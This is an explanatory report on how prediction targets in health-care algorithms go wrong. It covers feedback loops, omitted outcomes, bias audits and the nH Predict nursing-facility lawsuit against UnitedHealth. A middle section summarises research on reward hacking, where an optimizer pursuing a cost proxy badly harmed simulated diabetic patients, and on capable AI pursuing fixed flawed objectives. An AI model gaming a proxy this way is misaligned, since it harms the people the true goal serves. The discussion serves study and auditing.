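The distortion can grow if an organisation acts on a model's predictions and then retrains the model on the results. The following example is illustrative, and no public evidence shows that any named product was retrained this way.

Three patients need 10, 20 and 30 days in a nursing facility. A model that can't tell them apart forecasts the mean, 20 days, for each. The plan ends every stay by the forecast day, so the facility records stays of 10, 20 and 20 days. The developer retrains the model on these records. The forecast for the next three patients with the same needs falls to 16.7 days, then to 14.4 after another round.

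| Forecast for each patient | Recorded stays | Average error against recorded stays | Average error against days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10, 20, 20 | 3.3 days | 6.7 days |
| 16.7 days | 10, 16.7, 16.7 | 2.2 days | 7.8 days |
| 14.4 days | 10, 14.4, 14.4 | 1.5 days | 8.5 days |

Each new forecast is (10 + 2 × the old forecast) ÷ 3, so each round of retraining shrinks the part above 10 days by a third. After ten rounds, the forecast is 10.2 days. The model looks more accurate after each round even though its forecasts move further from what the patients need.

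The decline depends on the plan enforcing every forecast. Suppose instead that half of the patients who need more time get all of it, because a physician extends the stay or an appeal succeeds. The forecast then settles at 17.5 days, which is still too low on average, but it doesn't keep falling towards the shortest stay.

The remedy begins with recording why each stay ended. If the plan stopped paying on day 20, analysts know only that the patient needed at least 20 days. They can use survival analysis, a set of methods for incomplete durations, to treat the 20 days as a minimum, but these methods can't recover how much longer the patient would have stayed. To learn that, the plan has to let some stays continue until the patient's clinicians judge that they should end.

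### Outcomes that the objective leaves out

Even complete records don't help if the objective omits something important. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses this as omitted-payoffs bias, which occurs when decision-makers care about more than the predicted risk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse mathematically what happens when someone keeps optimizing such an objective.

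In this theoretical model, people value several things and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one thing means getting less of another. The objective counts only some of these things and never changes, and the optimizer pursues it as far as possible.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, so the process would not have settled.

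That alone needn't leave people worse off, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. An omitted good must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage, and every sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, total welfare eventually falls below any given level. The second condition holds, for example, when each thing people value brings diminishing returns, and total value and total cost are sums over the individual things.

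Suppose a hospital has 100 staff hours a week to divide between arranging discharges and teaching families to care for patients at home. The value of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, but the hospital's objective includes only discharges.

| Hours arranging discharges | Hours teaching families | Value the objective counts | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
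| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving from 20 hours to 50 raises both the counted value and the total. Beyond 50 hours, the counted value keeps rising while the total falls, and a manager who sees only the counted value has no reason to stop. The loss in this example is limited because teaching hours can't fall below zero, but a patient's health or a family's savings can fall much further.

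A cost objective fits the theorem's description whenever it counts only one payer's or one budget's costs, even though the theorem isn't about health care. Refusing Mrs. Ortega the extra week in a nursing facility saves her plan $4,760 and raises her risk of readmission or death by 4 percentage points. If the whole increase were readmissions at $15,000 each, the expected hospital cost would be $600. Her daughter might also take seven days of unpaid leave and lose $1,400. Including both costs would reduce the saving to $2,760, which doesn't account for Mrs. Ortega's pain or loss of function.

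If the label were post-acute spending, the full $4,760 would count as a gain. The hospital cost would fall in another of the plan's budgets, and no one's budget would include the lost wages. If Mrs. Ortega later moved to traditional Medicare, or needed long-term care that Medicaid paid for, the plan's records would omit those costs too. The theorem doesn't establish how large such shifts are in practice. Laws, appeals and dissatisfied members also limit how far plans optimize.

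Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted good at its present level, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. The fixed limits on harm in the hospital's specification serve this purpose, but enforcing them requires measuring readmissions, function and the burden on families. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it includes whatever people currently value most relative to the resources it uses. This works only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and people review the objective before much has changed. A plan that changes its review rules every month but checks patients' outcomes once a year would not meet the second condition.

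### When a correlated proxy stops being safe

The past correlation between short stays and good outcomes doesn't justify a plan's decision to measure less. The correlation is probably real, since patients who recover quickly leave early, but it arose while clinicians were deciding when patients were ready. If the plan starts ending stays early to save money, it will also send home patients who haven't recovered.

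*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this problem. A proxy is initially acceptable if it correlates with the true goal under some existing behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy serves the true goal less well than the existing behaviour did.

In one of their tests, a program decided how much insulin to give simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true goal was the patients' health, but the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. The two were correlated under the existing dosing policy. Health scores, in thousands of points, were −72.6 for the existing policy, −599.0 for a program trained on the proxy, and −43.4 for one trained directly on health.

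Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised the program for departing from the existing policy. Penalising differences in individual doses only returned the score to about where it began, because repeated small reductions in dose can push blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the blood-sugar levels and doses that patients experienced over time worked much better, with a score of −47.6. These scores have no direct meaning for real patients, but an insurer that checks only whether each decision resembles past decisions could miss the same kind of gradual harm.

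Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst result that is consistent with a given correlation. Let r be the correlation under existing practice, and P the improvement in the proxy, measured in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new policy changes the mix of situations that occur. In standard deviations of the true goal:

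improvement in the true goal ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

An improvement in health is therefore guaranteed only if P is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ². Suppose savings and health have a correlation of 0.8, and a plan raises early discharges from 10 to 50 percent of stays. Counting only that change, χ² is about 1.8, and savings must rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations to guarantee a benefit to health. If early discharges rise to 90 percent, χ² is about 7.1 and the required rise doubles to 1.6 standard deviations. If savings rise by less than the required amount, the past correlation no longer rules out harm, though harm may not occur. No improvement is guaranteed if the new policy creates situations that never occurred before.

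A proxy can be wrong in only one place and still cause serious harm. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one intermediate step, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the final goal. The optimizer can collect the small reward continually and the large one only rarely, so it stays at the intermediate step. A contractor paid for each early discharge could have a similar incentive, since it would be paid twice for a patient who is discharged, readmitted and discharged again without having recovered.

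The strength of the optimization also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies highly capable AI systems that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective. Under the paper's conditions, these systems produce disastrous results, but limiting their capability by the right amount prevents this and yields valuable results. The systems in the paper are far more powerful than a length-of-stay forecast, but the hospital's staff hours show the same pattern on a small scale.

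A care-management programme can optimize more strongly by raising its threshold so that it takes only patients with extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where over-optimizing a measure is useless from cases where it does harm. Which one happens depends on how often the measure contains very large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that are related to the goal.

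Suppose need and error both follow bell curves, are unrelated, and have variances of 4 and 1. At high thresholds, raising the threshold by one point then raises the average need of the selected patients by about 0.8 points. The score becomes less informative within the selected group as the threshold rises, but the programme still finds people with high need. In another example, where very large errors are common and occur mostly when need is low, the average need of the selected patients instead falls towards zero as the threshold rises. A cost score could behave like this if the highest bills came mainly from expensive operations that cure people. A hospital that reserved its programme places for the very highest scores would then fill them with patients who needed little nursing care.

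## Auditing the prediction target on past records

An organisation can check for label-choice bias with records it already holds, without changing anyone's care. It needs each patient's score, the label, and an outcome closer to the ideal target. Obermeyer and colleagues built the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* around this check. The playbook's four steps are to list every algorithm in use, screen each one for bias, retrain or drop those that fail, and make a permanent team responsible for preventing new cases.

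Even making the list can be difficult, because staff may not think of a score as an algorithm. The playbook suggests searching databases for fields with names such as "risk", "index" or "score", and making a senior executive responsible for the list. Someone then writes each algorithm's ideal target beside what it predicts. One of the playbook's examples is a mobility score that hospitals use to decide where patients go after discharge. The score covers physical movement and daily activities, but the decision depends on whether the patient can live at home without help. Two patients who walk equally badly may have very different prospects of living at home if only one can pay for a carer.

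Obermeyer and colleagues argue that no automated check can reveal label-choice bias, because a person has to state what the algorithm should have predicted. Ceccon and colleagues are more hopeful and propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements meant to detect biased labels from the data set alone, though they call it a proof of concept. For a cost model, a person still seems necessary, since accurate billing records don't show that the intended target was illness.

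### The audit step by step

1. Before anyone sees results, write down the decision, the cutoff, the groups to compare, and the largest gap between groups that the organisation will accept.
2. For a past year, collect every patient's score, the inputs available on the scoring date, the label, and at least one outcome closer to the ideal target. Include patients with low scores.
3. Sort patients into narrow bands by score. In each band, compare the groups' average value of the label.
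4. Repeat the comparison with the closer outcome in place of the label, and test the difference at the cutoff.
5. Retrain the model on other labels with the same inputs, using some of the patients, and score the rest.
6. Fill the same number of places under each label, and count who gains a place and who loses one.

If the groups differ in step 3, the model predicts its label badly for at least one group, and better training data may help. If they match, the auditor has ruled out that problem but still needs step 4 to test whether the label was the right one.

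Finding a closer outcome takes clinical work. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a medical centre that suspected that its emergency triage scale was biased, because the scale depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. The scale caught these critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

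The triage audit counted missed cases because a quick assessment of someone who turns out to be well uses few resources. In care management, each unnecessary enrolment takes a place from another patient, so the auditor should compare average need at equal scores.

Data on race are often incomplete. An auditor can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the method the playbook cites is meant for groups and is less suited to classifying individuals. *Year 1 of Medicare's Accountable Care Organization* notes that a race code commonly used in Medicare's research files works well for Black and White beneficiaries but misses many who are Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Pacific Islander. If an audit finds no gap for these groups, misclassification may be the reason.

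The care-management programme can also distort the audit by improving the health of the people it enrols. The auditor should repeat the comparison without those people, or use measurements taken before they joined.

### A worked example at the cutoff

Suppose a health plan enrols everyone whose score is above the 97th percentile. An auditor takes the members between the 96th and 98th percentiles, 400 in group A and 100 in group B, and confirms that both groups have the same average score. Spending over the next year also averaged about $31,000 in both groups, so the score is well calibrated on its label.

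Group A averaged 4.0 active chronic conditions and group B averaged 4.8. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary, was 2.5 in both groups.

Gap = 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8 conditions

Standard error = 2.5 × √(1/400 + 1/100) ≈ 0.28

95% interval = 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.28 ≈ 0.25 to 1.35

If the groups were equally ill, a gap this large would appear by chance only about four times in a thousand. That evidence is strong enough to justify a modest change. The plan should stop treating the score as a ranking of need at this cutoff and test other labels before it renews the contract.

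The interval starts at 0.25, so the evidence doesn't establish that the gap exceeds half a condition. If the plan had set half a condition as its limit in step 1, this interval would not be enough to show that the score meets the limit, although the true gap could still be within it. Anyone who wants to keep using the score should have to produce an interval that lies entirely within the limit. Otherwise a vendor could pass by supplying data on too few patients to detect a gap.

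With these numbers, the audit would detect a true gap of half a condition only about 43 percent of the time. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients. If the 500 records came from 300 people, some of them scored in more than one year, the real uncertainty would be larger than this formula gives, and the auditor would have to group the records by person to estimate it.

The result also doesn't explain why the gap exists or show that the programme would help the people it missed. And it doesn't justify simply adding points to everyone in group B, which would leave the order within each group unchanged.

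### Comparing alternative labels

Because the inputs and training method stay the same in step 5, any change in who is selected comes from the label. The auditor should then judge all the models on the same outcomes. Each model tends to do best on its own label, so these outcomes should include at least one that none of the models was trained to predict.

Counting the people who gain or lose a place reveals more than comparing group percentages. Suppose the plan has 300 places, and its cost model gives 255 to group A and 45 to group B. A model trained on chronic conditions gives them 222 and 78. Group B gains 33 places overall, but only 190 people are on both lists, so 110 people lose a place and another 110 gain one. If 72 of those who gain a place are in group A, then most of the people the cost model wrongly passed over, judged by the new label, were in the group it seemed to favour.

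Several labels may be reasonable, and the choice among them can matter more than the model's details. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, tested this on the synthetic version of the 2019 hospital data. They trained a model on each of the three labels that the 2019 team had compared, then combined the predictions using every possible set of weights. For nearly 5 percent of patients, selection depended on the weights. When they kept one label and varied the model slightly, with almost no loss of accuracy, selection depended on the model for only about 1 to 2 percent of patients.

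The mixture that selected the highest share of Black patients put 95 percent of the weight on chronic conditions and 5 percent on total cost. This shows how much a hospital could reduce a disparity, but not which mixture best measures need, because the team chose the weights for their effect on that share.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also looked for patients who are selected whatever weights are used. When the programme took the top 10 percent, more than half of those selected were in this group. A hospital could offer these patients places first, since the choice of label doesn't affect their selection, and then choose among the others by nurse assessment or by lottery.

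*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* gives a reason to look below the cutoff as well. With chronic conditions as the label, the AEquity tool detected no difference between Black and White patients ranked as high-risk, but among lower-risk patients it found differences whichever label was used. Many of the people a score wrongly passes over are in that lower-risk group.

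If past data include a credible comparison group, candidate labels should include the programme's benefit. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a Medicaid cohort study, found fewer acute care visits when staff prioritised outreach by predicted benefit rather than predicted risk.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a construct, and ask whether a measurement of it is reliable (repeatable) and valid (captures the construct). In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these ideas to algorithms and argue that many unfair results come from confusing a construct with its measurement.

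Timing alone can make a measure unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that added up wages over a one-month window. Someone paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could have both payments counted in one window, appear to earn twice their salary, and lose benefits. A risk score could jump in the same way if two months of hospital bills arrived together. An auditor can check for this by comparing scores calculated from data extracted a few weeks apart, for patients whose health hasn't changed.

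They divide validity into seven aspects and discuss the cost score under content, discriminant and predictive validity. The other entries in the table follow the same reasoning.

| Aspect | Question | A cost score used to measure need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since very ill people often have high bills |
| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and leave out everything else? | No, because spending also depends on access to care |
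| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be sound? | Agreement with a second cost score would prove little |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Yes, it reflects racial differences in access |
| Predictive | Is it related, as expected, to relevant facts outside the model? | Only partly, since patients with equal scores differ in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the construct? | Poorly, since it gives low need to many people who can't get care |
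| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker patients can lose places to healthier ones |

A test of a model's predictive validity compares its scores with facts that it was not built to predict. Most vendors would instead offer evidence of high predictive accuracy, which measures how well the model predicts its own label on new patients. Jacobs and Wallach also treat validity as a matter of degree, so no single test can settle it.

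### A statistical test of discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns one row of that table into a formal test. The analyst chooses at least one acceptable outcome, such as an unplanned admission, and one that the model should not predict, such as race or a different illness. The model passes if it predicts the acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

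The analyst first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, using a reserved set of patients. For each remaining patient, the analyst measures how far each recalibrated prediction was from what happened and compares the errors for the two outcomes. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the test ranks all the errors for each patient. The test limits the chance of passing a model that should fail, so a model may fail only because there was too little data.

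Coston tried the test on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race. A version that developers had trained specifically to conceal race also failed for race.

The test can mislead on health data because a model that has no information about individuals can still achieve a low error on a rare characteristic by predicting the average for everyone. Its mean squared error is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people with the characteristic. That is 0.09 for membership of a group that makes up 10 percent of patients, and 0.25 for an illness that affects half of them. The model would therefore seem to predict group membership better than illness, and recalibration doesn't remove this difference. In the law-school data, 93 percent of students were White, so part of the failure on race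 probably arose this way. But part of it was real, because in pairs of one White and one non-White student, the model gave the White student the higher score 89 percent of the time. In pairs of one student who passed the bar exam and one who failed, it gave the higher score to the one who passed only 76 percent of the time.

An auditor can reduce the problem by measuring, for each outcome separately, how much better the score predicts it than the average does. In care management, "had a planned operation" might be a more useful forbidden outcome than race, because a score that mainly identifies patients who had one serves the wrong purpose, whatever their race.

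Coston calls the test necessary but not sufficient. A model can pass because it predicts recorded diagnoses better than race, even if those diagnoses are a poor measure of illness. When a model fails with ample data, she advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting rather than adjust the model until it passes.

### Finding errors that averages hide

A model can be right on average for a whole population, and even for each racial group, but badly wrong for particular kinds of patient. Checking every combination of age, illness and medicine is impractical, and with hundreds of comparisons some would look alarming by chance. Modenesi and colleagues developed a local audit to find these patients. It sorts patients into "pockets" with similar predictors of illness.

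The audit divides the records at random, using 40 percent to build any models the auditor wants to compare, 30 percent to find the pockets, and 30 percent to test them. To find pockets, the researchers train 200 decision trees to predict the outcome, here the number of active chronic conditions. Each tree sorts patients into small groups by checking a series of details in their records. Two patients count as similar if many trees put them in the same group. Differences that don't help predict illness have little effect on similarity, because the trees seldom use them.

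The researchers link each patient to about 30 of the most similar others, keep only the mutual links, and use an algorithm to divide the resulting network into pockets. They also make a second, simpler set of pockets by weighting each input according to how strongly it predicts illness in a linear model. This set is better at catching errors that vary with one strong predictor, such as the number of earlier diagnoses.

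Neither method uses race, sex or the audited model's errors to form the pockets, so an auditor can compare several models on the same pockets. If a pocket has fewer than 100 test records from any group in a comparison, the auditor reports it as untested. The researchers widen the confidence intervals to keep the chance of at least one false alarm across the pockets near 5 percent.

The audit used 48,784 synthetic patient-years based on the 2019 hospital data. Because the commercial score predicted cost, it was first converted into a predicted number of conditions, with the patients kept in the same order. A negative number in the table means that the score predicted too little illness.

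| Patients | Predicted minus actual conditions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test records | −0.003 | −0.049 to 0.042 |
| Hypertension and many earlier conditions, a third of patient-years | −0.78 | −0.88 to −0.68 |
| Four healthier pockets | +0.19 to +0.72 | All above zero |
| Kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, 3 percent of patient-years | −3.4 | −4.0 to −2.7 |

The overall error is almost zero because the errors in the sickest and healthier groups cancel out. An auditor who checked only the average would have approved a score that predicted 4.3 conditions for patients who had 7.7, the patients a care-management programme most needs to find.

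The score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. There are two reasons for this gap. First, 49 percent of Black patient-years fell in the hypertension pocket, where the score was too low for both races, compared with 33 percent of White patient-years. Second, within that pocket, the underestimate was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients. Applying one correction to everyone in the pocket would fix the underestimate the two races share but leave the 0.61 gap.

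To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained two more models with the same inputs and method, one on cost and the other on the number of conditions. They converted both models' predictions to numbers of conditions, then calculated each model's average error for Black patients minus its average error for White patients. Subtracting the health-label model's result from the cost-label model's gave −0.47 conditions (95 percent interval, −0.58 to −0.35). Compared with training on health, training on cost lowered Black patients' predicted illness relative to White patients' by nearly half a condition.

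Both models make predictions for the same patients, so the actual numbers of conditions cancel in this subtraction. The paired gap therefore shows that the label changed the predictions, but not which model was closer to the truth. For that, we need the health-label model's own gap, which was only −0.13, so the cost-label model's gap was about −0.60. No pocket of the health-label model showed a detectable error or racial gap.

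The audit also found that the cost-label model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. This gap appeared in all five main pockets, and a check of race alone would have missed it. The health-label model had no such gap.

In simulations with planted errors, the audit located differences between groups better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when the error was unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome. False alarms about a pocket's average error rose to 9 percent when the records came from 150 units whose patients resembled one another, as patients of the same hospital might. An insurer that pools records from many hospitals should therefore set a stricter standard before acting on a flagged pocket. The hospital findings come from synthetic patients, so a buyer should repeat the audit on its own members.

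### When diagnoses depend on access to care

Most of these checks treat recorded diagnoses as the truth, and Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect bias in the outcome it uses. Recorded diagnoses miss people who rarely see a doctor. They also depend on the doctor's judgment, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that social context and limited resources can influence that judgment.

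In the worked example, suppose doctors have diagnosed 90 percent of the conditions in group A but only 80 percent of those in group B. The recorded averages of 4.0 and 4.8 then correspond to actual averages of about 4.4 and 6.0, and the gap is about 1.6 instead of 0.8. Unequal diagnosis can also hide a gap completely. If both groups averaged 4.0 recorded conditions, the score would pass, even though the actual averages would be about 4.4 in group A and 5.0 in group B.

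Medicare Advantage plans have financial reasons to record more diagnoses, which can inflate the count. To allow for this, *Evaluation of Low-Value Services Across Major Medicare Advantage Insurers and Traditional Medicare* reduced plan members' risk scores by 11 percent and excluded diagnoses that came from plans' own reviews of medical charts. An auditor who leaves those diagnoses in may mistake thorough coding for poor health.

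Some people don't appear in a hospital's records. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) estimates how badly a model could perform in the wider population. Its method gives more weight to types of people who are scarce in the records, using population data on characteristics such as income and education. It then assumes the worst about the remaining factors that determine who gets into the records. The method works only if those factors can be identified and every type of person appears in the records at least occasionally. It also takes the recorded outcome as given, so it can't correct for undiagnosed illnesses.

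Laboratory values avoid some of the problem, because a blood-sugar result doesn't depend on which diagnosis a doctor chose. But only people who had the test have a result. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on tested patients to predict high blood sugar, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predictions. Early results pointed disproportionately to patients of colour and poorer neighbourhoods. A model trained only on tested patients can rank untested ones wrongly, so it would be wise to also send kits to some randomly chosen people with low predictions. Even then, some people won't return the kit. Laboratory tests also miss pain, frailty and loneliness, and measuring devices can be biased. Pulse oximeters, for example, read blood oxygen differently across skin colours.

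Surveys can cover those missing things, including care that people needed but didn't get. They would also help with another of the playbook's examples, in which radiologists grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays but overlook causes of pain that affect underserved patients. But the people least likely to answer may be the sickest, those without a stable address, and those who speak another language. Errors in the answers can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men exaggerated their height more often and by more than women did. If one group tends to play down breathlessness, a survey will understate that group's need. Questions about specific tasks, such as climbing a flight of stairs, leave less room for such differences than asking people to rate their health from 1 to 5.

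In a blinded chart review, clinicians read a patient's notes without seeing the score, the spending or the recorded race, and rate the patient's need on a fixed scale. They can find a problem that a nurse described but nobody coded, and can disregard an unsupported diagnosis. They can't find an illness that never reached the chart, so this is the weakest remedy for people who rarely see a doctor. Blinding is also imperfect, because notes often mention a patient's language, job or neighbourhood.

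Reviewers will disagree most about what would have happened under a different decision. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines this problem for predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered, and several ways of filling in the missing outcome may be equally defensible. The same problem arises in judging whether a patient sent home on day 18 needed another week. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats experts' guesses as usable but imperfect labels, and recommends examining performance separately on certain and uncertain cases. At least two reviewers should therefore rate each chart independently, and the auditor should check whether the conclusion holds under each reviewer's ratings.

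Chart review is expensive, so the choice of charts matters. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) develops a way to spend a limited budget on the most informative records, use a model's predictions for the rest, and still calculate a confidence interval for the difference between groups. A simpler design is to read a random half of the charts near the cutoff and a random one in 20 of those well below it. Each low-scoring chart then represents 20 patients. If reviewers read 200 such charts from group B and find 4 patients with serious unmet needs, the score has probably missed about 80 such patients in that group. With only 4 cases, the true number could easily be 25 or 200, which is a good reason to read more low-scoring charts before relying on the estimate.

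## Length-of-stay predictions and nursing-facility coverage: the nH Predict case

No outsider appears to have audited nH Predict in this way. The tool forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Its developer, naviHealth, reviews post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans, and UnitedHealth Group bought the company in 2020 for $2.5 billion. Much of the public information about the tool comes from a lawsuit in which patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using it to override doctors. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has decided who is right. UnitedHealth's account rests partly on sworn statements by its own staff, which carry more weight than an allegation but have not been tested at trial.

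### What the tool forecasts

Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, gave the fullest official description of nH Predict in a sworn declaration that UnitedHealth Group filed in February 2026. She says the tool estimates a patient's length of stay, likely functional recovery, therapy intensity, chance of returning to hospital, and need for help after discharge. It also shows where similar patients went after discharge. Its data come only from stays in nursing facilities.

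Druga doesn't explain what makes two patients similar. Citing reporting by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news site, the plaintiffs say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group denies the whole paragraph containing this description in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). That paragraph also alleges that the forecast fixes when payment stops, so it's unclear from the denial which part the company disputes.

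nH Predict was probably trained to predict how many days earlier patients stayed, which partly reflects who was paying. If some of the training records came from plans that naviHealth already managed, the tool may have learned from stays that naviHealth had ended.

Within the benefit's overall limits, Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility while the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. The rule doesn't set a typical number of days, so a patient who meets that test on day 25 still qualifies, even if most similar patients had gone home by day 17. A coverage decision should therefore ideally be based on the patient's condition on the day of the review, which isn't yet known when a forecast is made at admission.

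### How a typical stay becomes a limit

Suppose ten patients have the same records as Mrs. Ortega, and they need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25 and 29 days in the facility. The average is 17 days, so a forecast of 17 is right for the group. But four patients need longer. If the plan stops paying for everyone after day 17, those four lose 27 days of care between them, and the plan saves $18,360 at $680 a day.

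The same forecast could help all ten if it were used for planning. It takes time to order a walking frame, arrange home nursing and perhaps find a relative who can stay for a week. UnitedHealth says that care coordinators use nH Predict for this purpose. A family told to expect discharge around day 17 can start preparing, provided the date moves if the patient recovers slowly.

A range would be harder to mistake for a limit than a single number. The report for this group could state that eight in ten similar patients needed between 10 and 25 days. UnitedHealth's description mentions an estimated length of stay but not a range.

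### From forecast to notice of non-coverage

naviHealth has about 1,500 care coordinators working on continued-stay reviews. It also has about 122 medical directors, the physicians who decide whether to refuse coverage. The middle column of the table gives UnitedHealth's account of the process. The last column lists ways in which the forecast could influence the outcome, not things that anyone has proved.

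| Step | UnitedHealth's account | How pressure to follow the forecast could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | nH Predict estimates the stay and the patient's needs at discharge. | Staff and family may come to treat one number as the expected end date. |
| Review date | The coordinator sets it, using the forecast and clinical judgment. | A review just before the forecast day makes the patient justify staying at that point. |
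| Review | The coordinator collects the facility's records, then approves more days or refers the case to a physician. | A coordinator with a length-of-stay target has a reason to refer patients she would otherwise approve. |
| Physician's decision | A medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's own records. | A physician who sees the forecast, or has little time, may lean on it. |
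| Notice | If the physician refuses, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. | The patient gets a detailed explanation only after appealing, and may never learn of the forecast. |

UnitedHealth's main defence is that coordinators can approve care but only physicians can deny it. This is an important safeguard, but coordinators still choose which cases the physicians see. Suppose a coordinator reviews 100 patients and refers 20, and the physicians refuse 12 of them. Her manager then presses her to shorten stays, so she starts referring 40 in every 100. She would previously have approved the additional 20 herself, so if the physicians judge each patient strictly by Medicare's criteria, they should approve most of them, and refusals should stay close to 12. If refusals rise to 24, the physicians are largely following her referrals. An auditor with access to naviHealth's records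 could check for this pattern.

UnitedHealth's lawyers also claim more in their brief than Druga states in the declaration they cite. They write that medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization. Druga says that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a nursing-facility request to a medical director. She also says that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. She does not say what the physicians did with those reports, which they may have ignored, or whether physicians can see the forecast when they decide if a patient may stay longer.

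### The alleged 1 percent target

The plaintiffs, citing a STAT investigation published on 14 November 2023, allege that managers set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the days that nH Predict projected. They also allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections. UnitedHealth denies both claims. The complaint doesn't independently confirm the claim about targets, because it relies on STAT's reporting, which drew on staff accounts.

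If the target existed, its effect would depend on how many patients managers averaged it over. For a 17-day forecast, 1 percent is about four hours, and only one of the ten patients in the example needs a stay that close to the forecast. Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients whose needs vary as much as those ten patients' needs, and she lets everyone stay as long as necessary. Even if the forecasts are right on average, her patients' average stay would be within 1 percent of the average forecast only about one time in seven. To meet the target reliably, she would have to influence when patients leave, which would mean ending some stays sooner if her average was too high.

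If the same target applied to the average of 10,000 such patients, it would be easy to meet without any pressure, and a company could use it simply to check its forecasts. STAT's account, as the plaintiffs report it, doesn't specify the scale, but disciplining individual employees would make sense only if managers measured individuals.

In February 2026, UnitedHealth Group objected to handing over coordinators' performance measures, arguing that the measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't refuse coverage. It agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Those documents could resolve the concern about physicians' pay, but the alleged target would take effect through the coordinators.

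### Denial rates after naviHealth took over

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS handled requests for post-acute care. Between 2019 and 2022, all three denied these requests far more often than requests for other care, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials* (2024). The American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials* reports that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of post-acute care requests in 2020 and 22.7 percent two years later.

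The two figures show a steep rise in UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate after naviHealth had already started reviewing its cases in July 2019. People often describe them as a comparison of denials before and after naviHealth, but the 2020 figure comes from after the reviews began. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles disputes over evidence in the lawsuit, cited the Senate report for the statement that the rate more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

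Even a true baseline from 2018 couldn't isolate the tool's effect. Along with the software, UnitedHealthcare gained a new contractor with its own reviewers, training and procedures. UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate report discusses other tools, including an automatic authorization model and a proposed system for flagging denials that patients were likely to appeal. The pandemic disrupted hospital and nursing-facility care over the same period.

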